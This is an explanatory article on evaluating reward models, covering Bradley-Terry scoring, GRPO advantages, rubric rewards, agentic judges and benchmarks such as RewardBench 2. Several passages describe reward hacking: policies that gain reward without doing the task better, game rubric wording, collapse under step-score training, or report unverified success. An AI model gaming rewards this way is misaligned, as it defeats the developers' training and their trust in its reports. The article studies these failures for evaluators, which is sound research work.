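# Evaluating reward models for agentic and rubric-based reinforcement learning

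## How reward models are used in training

A reward model is a learned model that scores a language model's outputs. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT and in which the scores stand in for human raters' preferences. Developers now also use reward models to grade open-ended answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria) and to grade agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Evaluating a reward model means checking whether its scores are right and whether training on them improves a language model.

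### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the situation is a prompt and, in the simplest case, the action is the whole response. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes training as a loop. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each response. The algorithm then computes which changes to the policy's parameters would make each response more probable, and applies them in proportion to how good the response was, or reverses them if it was bad. The updated policy generates the next batch of responses, and the loop repeats, often thousands of times.

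In a classic reinforcement learning problem, the reward is part of the environment. Lambert's example is a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, where the correctness of the reward isn't in question. A reward model only approximates what its makers want, and training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including outputs the model overrates. Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward without doing the task better. To limit it, developers usually keep a frozen copy of the policy from before training and subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the two models' output probabilities drift apart. This penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence multiplied by a constant β. Increasing β keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves the optimiser less free to pursue reward.

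### Kinds of reward model

The most common kind of reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers build it by adding a small output layer to an existing language model, then train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a rater preferred one response to the other. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, raters ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking yielded a set of pairs.

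Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Training makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. Equal scores correspond to a probability of 50%, a lead of one point to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a lone score of 4.2 means nothing until there is another score to set beside it. Raters often record how strongly they prefer a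 response as well, but developers mostly discard that information. Meta built it into the loss for Llama 2 and took it out again for Llama 3, having seen little benefit at scale.

Another kind of reward model writes a judgment before it gives a score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls these models generative, and calls those that output a number directly discriminative. A generative judge can be an ordinary language model with a grading prompt or a model trained for the job. In an early and widely copied prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the judge sees two answers to a question and writes a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. Other judges rate a single response on a scale, and some systems use the probability of the verdict word as the score. Because a judge samples its text, it can give the same response different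 scores on different runs. Developers often reduce this variation by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model pick its most probable words.

Where answers are right or wrong, developers can train a reward model on correctness instead of preference. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a response ends in the correct answer, while a process reward model scores every step of the reasoning. Zhong and colleagues write that outcome scoring is easier to build and suits tasks with many possible routes, but passes solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Step scores give the policy more to learn from, but they cost far more to label, and it is often unclear what makes an intermediate step correct. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that step scores produced a better policy than outcome scores on two mathematics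 benchmarks in experiments with a small model. But it also says that roughly 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a widely used set of step labels from well-trained annotators. Gold labels, the reference judgments that evaluators compare a reward model with, can also contain errors.

A rubric reward model grades a response on each criterion separately and combines the marks. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), for instance, one model writes the rubric for a prompt, and a judge then writes a short rationale for each criterion and marks the response 0 or 1 on it. The score is the weighted average of the marks.

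### What the update takes from the scores

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a very popular training algorithm. The older standard, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains an additional model to predict how much reward to expect, and measures each response against the prediction. GRPO does without the additional model. The policy answers the same prompt several times, 64 times in *DeepSeekMath*, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. The advantage of attempt i, which sets the direction and size of its update, is

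Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where R₁ to R_G are the rewards of the G attempts and std is their standard deviation. When there is one reward per response, every token of the response receives the same advantage.

Suppose four attempts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7, the standard deviation is about 0.14, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A harsher reward model that gave 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 would produce the same advantages, because the mean would fall by the same amount as the scores. So scoring every attempt at a prompt too high or too low by the same amount doesn't affect the advantages. But if the reward model overrates only one attempt, it distorts the advantages of the whole group, because the others are compared with a higher mean. If all four attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.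 *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) trains only on attempts with a nonzero advantage.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. When rewards are 0 or 1 and eight of sixteen attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. When only one succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division to remove this extra weight on prompts where nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed. The objection to dropping it is that a rare success on a hard prompt may be just what the policy should learn from. With learned scores, the division also magnifies small differences that may be only noise in the reward model. For example, four attempts scoring 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 get advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

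Best-of-N sampling is a simpler use of the same scores. The policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy itself does not change. If the scores are 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first response, and the other three scores could be anything below 0.7 without changing the result. Group-relative training uses the mean and standard deviation of all four scores, so errors in the lower scores also push the policy in the wrong direction. A reward model can therefore be good enough for best-of-N sampling but still work poorly for training.

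### Rubrics where no program can check the answer

Developers often do not need a learned reward model when a program can check the answer. In mathematics and coding, they base rewards on programmatic checks, such as comparing the final answer with a known solution or running unit tests. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. No such check exists for most medical advice. One alternative is a reward model trained on preference pairs, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that these models need large numbers of comparisons and tend to rely on surface features such as length and formatting. Another is a judge that gives a single overall score, but *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) cites evidence that such scores can be unreliable when there is no single correct answer.

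A rubric replaces the overall mark with several narrower criteria. One prompt in Gunjal and colleagues' data describes a patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. Its rubric gives a weight of 5 to applying the right formula, 5 to recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 to explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, and −1 to leaving out the risks of overcorrection.

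Negative criteria need some care in the arithmetic. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

R = (total weight of positive criteria met + total |weight| of negative criteria avoided) / (total |weight| of all criteria)

which always lies between 0 and 1. Take a rubric with weights 5, 3 and −2. A response meets the first criterion, misses the second, and avoids the fault that the third describes. It earns 5 + 0 + 2 = 7 points out of 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, a reward of 0.7. Had it committed the fault, the reward would have been 0.5. One oddity follows from the formula: an empty response commits no faults, so it earns 0.2. (In the data that Mahmoud and colleagues actually trained on, all weights were positive.) In their weighted-sum version Gunjal and colleagues turn faults round, so that "the response avoids misinformation"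 becomes something to satisfy. The oddity remains, since an empty response avoids misinformation too and can still collect that credit.

They compared that weighted sum with a looser method, in which the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. The looser method did better overall. Although hand-set weights are easier to inspect, the researchers found that they can be brittle. In a separate test, rubrics without importance labels trained a slightly better policy than rubrics with them (38.8% against 37.2%), so the exact weights may matter less than the formula suggests.

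For the main experiment, language models used reference answers to write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, answered each prompt sixteen times, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and the policy was updated with GRPO. The comparison policy was trained on an overall 1-to-10 score that the same judge gave without a rubric. The rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%.

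The larger number needs discounting. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain may come from a policy that has adapted to that particular judge. Multiple-choice accuracy is much less open to this objection, and there the gain is smaller. The reference answers did a good deal of the work as well. In a follow-up, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

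| Source of the reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

In the paper's table, showing the judge a reference answer adds almost eight points, and turning that answer into a rubric adds about four more. A rubric without a reference does roughly as well as a reference without a rubric, so it is useful when nobody has written a reference answer. The weakest rubric variant beats the judge with a reference answer by only 0.3 points, which hardly supports the paper's conclusion that it is clearly better.

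Rubrics have since spread to tasks that already have programmatic checks. A check on the final answer does not assess the reasoning behind it, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which rubrics penalise spurious steps that the check would miss. Rubric-based rewards depend strongly on the quality of the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes when describing the method.

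### What changes when the policy is an agent

In ordinary RLHF, an episode is one prompt and one response. An agent's episode can be longer. The policy writes a request to a tool, a surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the policy continues from there, possibly for many rounds. A reward model for agents has to score the whole trajectory, which is the full record of reasoning, actions, tool outputs and final answer.

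Lambert gives the example of a user who asks a model to move all the research papers in a downloads folder to another directory and rename them by date. The agent's last message may report that every paper is in place, but a judge that sees only this message cannot check the disk to confirm it. A judge that sees the whole trajectory has more evidence, but it must find the decisive step in a long record, much of which is tool output. Developers usually exclude tool output from the training update because the policy did not write it. The agent may also complete the request but overwrite an unrelated file along the way, which a program that looks only for the papers in the new directory would miss.

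Longer tasks also make the reward less informative about individual actions. With one reward at the end, GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the policy wrote, so in a failed attempt, training makes forty sensible actions less likely along with the one fatal mistake. Step-by-step scores could separate them, but would require the labelling already described. Attempts are also harder to compare, because two attempts at the same task face different situations once their actions differ. Results from single responses may not carry over to agent tasks. Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric rewards only in medicine and science, and they leave tool use and other agent tasks to future work.

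### Agreement with labels and usefulness in training

Evaluators can test a reward model in two ways. They can measure how often it agrees with gold labels on a fixed set of responses or trajectories, which takes little compute and is easy to repeat. Or they can train a policy on the reward model and measure the policy by some other means. This requires a training run, and the result depends on the policy, the prompts and the algorithm as well as the reward model.

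The formulas above show how the two results can differ. If a judge scores every attempt at a prompt too high by the same amount, it disagrees with the gold labels each time, but GRPO trains the policy exactly as it would with a correct judge. A scorer that ranks other models' responses almost perfectly may still give sixteen attempts by one policy the same score, in which case the policy learns nothing from them. The policy also changes during training and may start to produce responses unlike any in the fixed test set.

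In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on a benchmark of labelled responses and found that the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' performance in best-of-N sampling. When they used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, the benchmark helped identify the weak reward models but was a poor guide to the best one, and some top scorers produced disappointing policies. They conclude that accuracy on such a benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training.

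## What surveys of reward modelling say about evaluation

Six surveys from 2025 and 2026 classify the research on reward models and judges. Their most useful advice for choosing or testing a reward model is to start with its type and intended use, because a test that suits one use can be misleading for another. They contain much less evidence on whether reward models that test well produce better policies, and very little on group-relative training.

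### How the surveys divide the field

Zhong and colleagues published an early survey in April 2025. It has three parts: where preferences come from (people or other language models), how a reward model turns them into scores, and how developers use the scores. For evaluation, it has only two short lists of benchmarks, one for models that score whole responses and one for models that score steps. Besides the cost of training runs and their dependence on the policy, Zhong and colleagues give another reason testing was still immature. Labelled pairs are fairly easy to collect, but reward models are so sensitive to style, subject and format that one set of pairs isn't enough. The survey covers rewards for long agent tasks only as future work.

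Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, focus on reasoning and classify reward models by granularity (whole responses or steps), form (discriminative or generative), and whether the model scores one response at a time (pointwise) or compares two (pairwise). They leave out work that relies only on programmatic checks. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) include such work in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. They divide rewards into learned, rule-based and self-assigned, and sort the learned ones by architecture, granularity and what the score means. Their literature search ends in April 2025, before most research on rubric rewards was published.

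Two surveys from 2026 are about rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* classifies them by whether they grade the output or the steps, and by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric marks several dimensions, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) base their classification on Bayesian statistics. They treat general principles that apply to every prompt as a prior distribution over criteria, P(R), and the rubric for prompt x as coming from the conditional distribution P(R | x). The methods range from fixed principles to criteria that change during training. They acknowledge that most of the systems have no explicit probabilities, so the notation is useful for classifying methods but not for predicting which will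 work.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) classifies judges by how they reach a verdict. An agentic judge carries out checks, such as running code or opening a file, and uses the results to reach its verdict. Repeating an overall score several times and taking a vote does not count as agentic. The survey groups the techniques under four mechanisms: planning, memory, tools and collaboration between judges.

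| Survey | Ways of testing it covers | Main advice to a tester |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Benchmarks for response scores and step scores | Use varied tests, since one set of pairs is not enough |
| Liu and colleagues | Pairwise accuracy, correctness labels, best-of-N, guiding a search | Match the test to the model's type, then to its job |
| Pan and colleagues | Reward metrics, benchmarks and their contamination | Guard against test data that leaked into training |
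| *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* | Four aspects of rubric reliability, rubric benchmarks | Consider alternatives to rubrics when many different answers are valid |
| Shan and Shao | A drift metric, four signs of reward hacking | Re-score a fixed set of responses during training |
| You and colleagues | Test-time selection, downstream training, fixed benchmarks | Build tests in which the judge has to find evidence |

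Papers can classify the same reward model in conflicting ways. Liu and colleagues classify RM-R1, which writes its own criteria before judging, as a rubric-based generative model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* lists it among process-level rubrics, and You and colleagues use it as a baseline without agentic checks. The label matters because it suggests how to test the model. A process-level label suggests testing on labelled reasoning steps, whereas You and colleagues compare RM-R1 with other judges on pairs of whole responses.

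Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of process labels. The first records whether a step is correct, and the second estimates how likely the step is to lead to the right answer. A correct step doesn't always improve the chance of success, so a reward model trained on the second kind may do poorly on a benchmark built from the first and still guide a search well.

The surveys include tables comparing them with rival surveys, but these tables are not much help in choosing between them. Liu and colleagues give their own survey full marks on all seven criteria. Pan and colleagues say that Liu and colleagues' survey mentions reward hacking only briefly, but the revised version of that survey has a section on the subject, with five groups of remedies.

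### Choosing a model and a test

Liu and colleagues give the clearest procedure. The tester first identifies the reward model's granularity, form and modality (text only, or images and other media as well). The main benchmark should match these properties and the subject area. The tester then adds prompts and responses unlike the training data, and inputs altered in ways that should not change the verdict, such as paraphrases. Finally, the tester measures how well the model performs in its intended use, whether that is best-of-N sampling, guiding a search, filtering data or reinforcement learning.

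Testing on unfamiliar inputs is justified because reward models can lose accuracy on them. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 70.3% when researchers translated the prompts into other languages, and to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the responses with random ones. Translation is the cleaner test, because random words can change which response is better. Pan and colleagues add the theoretical argument that a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^H possible responses of H tokens, and no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of them. A fixed test set is therefore most informative at the start of training, before the policy's responses drift away from familiar ones.

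Liu and colleagues favour generative reward models for accuracy and discriminative ones for speed. One comparison used two reward models built on the same base model. Each picked the best of a policy's 32 attempts at physics questions, which were outside the reward models' training domain. The discriminative model's picks were right about 64% of the time and the generative model's about 73%. But generative models took roughly five times as long in fairly controlled comparisons, and RM-R1 wrote about 900 tokens where a faster model wrote one. A training run has to score every attempt at every prompt, so the extra time adds up. Liu and colleagues suggest a cascade, in which a model that needs little compute scores everything and one that needs more scores only the uncertain, high-stakes or top-ranked cases.

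Whether it is better to score steps or whole solutions depends on how the reward model is used. When GPT-4 produced 1,860 solutions to each problem in a mathematics benchmark, a step-scoring model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model that scored whole solutions. The advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* found that training on step scores produced the better policy, but Liu and colleagues describe a GRPO experiment in which training on step scores alone led to reward hacking and collapse. They leave open whether the weakness lies in step scoring itself or in its implementation so far.

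In their survey, Liu and colleagues recommend pointwise models for reinforcement learning and keep pairwise ones for small sets of close candidates. Judging 16 attempts at a prompt takes 16 pointwise judgments, while comparing every pair takes 120. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. However, another survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, cites JudgmentBench, a benchmark of expert legal tasks where rubric scores recovered the quality ranking with a correlation of only 0.15, against 0.91 for pairwise comparison. On tasks like these, a developer may have to accept a poor ranking or use several times as many judgments to get a good one.

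### Testing rubrics

A rubric reward can fail even when its judge is competent. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* divides reliability into four dimensions: whether the criteria are good, whether the judge applies them faithfully, what limits the method has in principle, and whether someone can tamper with it.

The first problem is that model-written rubrics tend to focus too much on features such as format and length. The second is bias, which the survey divides into biases of the judge and biases of the prompt. For example, a judge may favour its own outputs however the prompt is worded, and the order of the criteria may change the scores whichever model is judging. A tester who varies only the judge or only the prompt will miss one kind of bias.

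The survey draws too strong a conclusion from a proof about fixed rubrics. The proof shows that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some true objective with which the rubric's scores have no correlation. The survey concludes that fixed rubrics are mathematically certain to fail across tasks. But the proof only rules out a rubric that works for every possible objective, so a particular rubric may still work well on the tasks its makers had in mind.

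In one attack, small, natural-looking edits to a rubric cut accuracy in a chosen domain by up to 27.9%, while scores on the usual benchmarks held steady. Anyone who rewords a rubric should therefore retest it on the tasks where it will be used. For tasks with many valid answers, the survey suggests comparing responses directly or counting errors, since errors are often easier to list than the features of every good answer.

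Shan and Shao are more concerned with what happens to a rubric during training. They propose a measure of semantic drift, meaning a change in how a criterion works in practice although its text stays the same:

Drift(c, t) = 1 − corr(sₜ, s₀)

Here s₀ and sₜ are the scores for criterion c on a fixed set of responses, at the start of training and at iteration t. If both sets of scores rank the responses in the same order, the rank correlation is 1 and the drift is 0. Shan and Shao say that nobody has yet validated the measure.

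The survey's drift measure also covers less than intended. The survey lists three causes of drift: the policy's responses change, the policy learns to game the criterion's wording, or the judge itself changes. The measure can detect only changes in the judge, because it uses fixed reference responses. An unchanged judge will keep giving these the same scores, apart from sampling noise, so the measure stays near zero however badly the policy games the criterion. To detect gaming, the survey suggests comparing rubric scores with human preferences, checking whether a response did what it claims, looking for odd correlations between criteria, and grading again with a different rubric. These checks are sensible, but the survey gives no thresholds or error rates for them.

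### Judges that gather evidence

You et al. argue that some verdicts need evidence from outside the text, as when an agent reports that it has moved files. To find out whether agentic judges are better in general, they collected published scores on three sets of response pairs (RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) and ran released code to fill the gaps. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent.

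| Judge | Agentic checks | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Yes | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Modeling | Yes | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Yes | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Yes | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Yes | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| RRM | No | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | No | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| Think-RM | No | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |

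The agentic judges do not consistently outperform the non-agentic ones. TIR-Judge, which can run code, leads on the first two benchmarks but scores slightly below RRM and RM-R1 on JudgeBench. The other four agentic judges score below all three non-agentic judges on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Results are mixed even in mathematics, where running code should help most. TIR-Judge beats the best non-agentic judge by 91.9% to 83.9% on RM-Bench's mathematics section but loses by 71.8% to 83.2% on JudgeBench's.

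This is weak evidence against tools, because the judges differ in other ways too. They have different base models, and the three non-agentic ones were trained specifically to judge with written reasoning. The scores for those three and for TIR-Judge come from published tables, so differences in test set-up may also matter. An agentic judge also has little chance to show its strength on these benchmarks, because each item is a pair of responses with no disk or web page to inspect. You et al. draw the same conclusion and call for benchmarks that test whether looking for evidence makes verdicts more reliable.

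They add two requirements for such tests. Evaluators should report what evidence each judge could reach, since a judge with access to the final state of a system has an easier task than one that reads only the log. If a judge may decline to decide, evaluators should report both its accuracy and the share of cases it decided, because it could score well by answering only the easy ones. Reliability also depends on the judge's intermediate work, because a judge can check the wrong claim or misread a tool's output and still give a verdict that looks well supported.

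### The link to training

Liu and colleagues go furthest in examining downstream performance, with their own experiment. They compared six step-scoring reward models' scores on ProcessBench with how well each model helped two policies solve MATH500 problems, using best-of-N sampling and two kinds of search. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a mathematical solution. Models that were better at finding errors generally led to better answers, but their ranking on ProcessBench did not reliably predict their ranking on MATH500. Skywork-PRM-7B was only moderate on ProcessBench but came first in four of the six combinations of policy and method.

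The experiment covers six models and one set of problems and did not involve training a policy, so it supports a claim about choosing answers but not about reinforcement learning. It still casts doubt on simple accuracy thresholds. Pan and colleagues, for example, advise using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a solution, only with a reward model that is at least 90% accurate.

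Liu et al. also report that rankings on the original RewardBench had rank correlations between −0.4 and 0.4 with best-of-N results. Malik et al. found a correlation of 0.87 for its successor, so the strength of the relationship depends heavily on the benchmark. For reinforcement learning, Liu et al. rely on earlier studies, in which a moderately accurate reward model sometimes trained a better policy than a more accurate one. You et al. list downstream training as one of their three settings, but their own comparison uses only fixed benchmarks. Pan et al. warn that gains after training are hard to attribute to the reward. Shan and Shao similarly note that rubric methods are hard to compare because they use different base models and training set-ups and have no standard benchmark for controlled comparison.

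Group-relative training needs a measure of how well the reward model separates several attempts by the same policy at the same prompt. None of the metrics that Liu and colleagues review captures this. Pairwise accuracy usually concerns responses from a fixed data set, and a best-of-N score depends only on which attempt the reward model ranks first. The closest metric they mention is reward variance, the spread of scores over the current policy's outputs, which earlier work linked to faster learning in RLHF. It does not carry over directly to GRPO. Multiplying every score by ten makes the variance a hundred times larger but leaves the advantages unchanged, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

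*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a related problem but does not measure it. Rubrics separate poor responses from acceptable ones more easily than good ones from excellent ones, so scores bunch together as the policy improves. In group-relative training, more and more groups would then contain only ties or small differences that may be judge noise. Shan and Shao's drift measure could miss this because it correlates scores across a varied set of prompts, and a judge can order easy and hard prompts correctly while ranking the attempts at each one almost at random.

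## Pairwise accuracy and the benchmarks built on it

The most common test of a reward model uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, where people, a program or other models have already decided which response is better. Researchers call the better one the chosen response and the other one the rejected response. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. For N pairs,

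Accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[r(xᵢ, chosenᵢ) > r(xᵢ, rejectedᵢ)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random scoring gets 50%. Only the order of the two scores matters, so the measure can compare reward models that use completely different scales.

### RewardBench and RM-Bench

*RewardBench*, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. Its pairs fall into four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Many of the rejected responses contain a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Reward models soon scored close to the maximum. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists a score of 95.0% for INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

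RM-Bench, from the same year, tests whether a response's style can skew a reward model's scores. Land and Bikel (2026) describe its construction in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. For the chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote a good response, and the benchmark's makers then produced a rejected version with factual errors. Each response exists in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. In the Easy pairs the chosen response has the more elaborate style, in the Normal pairs the styles match, and in the Hard pairs the rejected response has the more elaborate style.

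The differences can be large. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores of 88.9% on Easy, 71.9% on Normal and 42.1% on Hard for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, from the Chinese company Skywork. The Hard score is below the 50% expected from random guessing. A later Skywork model, trained on 40 million preference pairs, scores 97.6%, 96.9% and 93.5%.

### How RewardBench 2 works

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of them are unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations of language models. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. The reward model must score the correct response above all three, so random scoring gets 25%.

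| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some of them requested by the researchers | Two language models, which must agree |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | It breaks a constraint such as "answer without the letter u" | Programmatic checks, then manual review |
| Math | 183 | A wrong answer | Majority vote among sampled answers, then manual review |
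| Safety | 450 | It complies where it should refuse | GPT-4o with rubrics, then human checks |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question | The construction itself: a model rewrote the prompt before answering |
| Ties | 102 | It is not among the valid answers | Manual review |

A single accuracy figure combines labels produced in different ways. In Factuality, GPT-4o first sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four responses. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of prompts on which the two models disagreed. In Focus, they checked the method by hand but did not check every item.

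The Ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines two conditions. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones:

lowest correct − highest incorrect > highest correct − lowest correct

Suppose a reward model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 1.6 and "brown" 0.5. The gap between "green" and "brown" is 1.1 and the spread between "red" and "green" is 0.4, so the model meets both conditions. If "red" instead gets 3.0 and "green" 1.0, the order is still right, but the gap is now 0.5 and the spread 2.0, so the model fails the second condition.

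The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but not all of the drop is due to harder material. INF-ORM, for example, falls from 95.0% to 76.5%. A model that misjudges 5% of pairs can fail at most 15% of four-way prompts, since each compares the correct response with three others. The new format could therefore explain a fall to about 85%, and harder prompts and responses would have to explain the rest.

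### Current scores

The leading model in Malik and colleagues' table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, has only 8 billion parameters. The table below gives its results and those of three others, in per cent. LMUnit and Gemini are generative judges.

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 79.9 |
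| Precise Instruction Following | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 50.0 |
| Math | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 77.0 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 96.4 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 72.9 |
| Average of the six | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 78.4 |

These results are from 2025, and much stronger general-purpose models have come out since. Skywork's 84.1% was still among the highest scores in a June 2026 comparison, *Skill-RM*, where a rubric-based system called Auto-Rubric reached 82.3%.

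The averages hide large differences between domains. The rubric-learning method in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) scores 81.9% on Precise Instruction Following, against 64.1% for Skywork's model, but only 72.4% on Safety, against 96.7%. For a developer who needs one of these skills, the domain score is more useful than the average, though it comes from a small sample. On 160 prompts, a score of 66.3% has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

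Scores that different papers report on the same benchmark may not be comparable. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each four-way item into three pairs, which raises the chance level to 50%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties. For generative models, Malik and colleagues tried two prompts, one asking for the best of four responses and one asking for a separate rating of each, and reported the better result.

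### What the order of scores leaves out

Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure the size of the margin between two scores. Two reward models that score responses from 0 to 1 can both reach 100% accuracy on a benchmark, even if the first always separates the two responses by 0.01 and the second by 0.5. If irrelevant differences in wording, which the benchmark doesn't contain, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score, the first model would order only about 56% of pairs correctly, while the second would almost never make a mistake.

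The margin also matters when training includes a divergence penalty. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.05, a reward gain of 0.01 offsets the penalty for 0.2 units of divergence from the starting policy, and a gain of 0.5 offsets the penalty for 10 units. GRPO removes this difference in scale, because with two attempts it assigns advantages of +1 and −1 under either model. But with the first model, the noise would give the better attempt the negative advantage 44% of the time. Raw margins can't replace accuracy, though, because they depend on each reward model's scale.

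Ordinary pairs also don't test for arbitrary preferences among equally good answers. Suppose "red" and "green" are both correct, but a reward model always scores "red" far above "green". This doesn't lower its score on a benchmark that only compares correct colours with incorrect ones, but in training the policy would learn to answer "red" every time. Ties tests for this, and models can rank differently on it than they do overall. LMUnit scores nine points higher on Ties than the Skywork model that beats it overall. But Ties has only 102 prompts with short, countable answers, and it is much harder to tell when two long medical answers or two agent trajectories are equally good.

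A benchmark may also be easier than training because its responses come from different models. In training, the reward model compares several attempts by one policy, which may share the same style and many of the same mistakes. Malik and colleagues partly tested this in the Factuality domain. They built some sets with all four responses from one model and others with responses from several, and found no clear difference in difficulty. Scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. Mixing models therefore does not seem to make factual errors easier to spot, although the experiment covered only one domain and did not use responses from a policy being trained.

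In the same experiment, the origin of the errors had a clearer effect. Reward models did worst when all the rejected responses contained natural mistakes, and better when the writing model was prompted to insert errors. The final Factuality set includes both kinds, so it may be somewhat easier than judging a policy's own mistakes.

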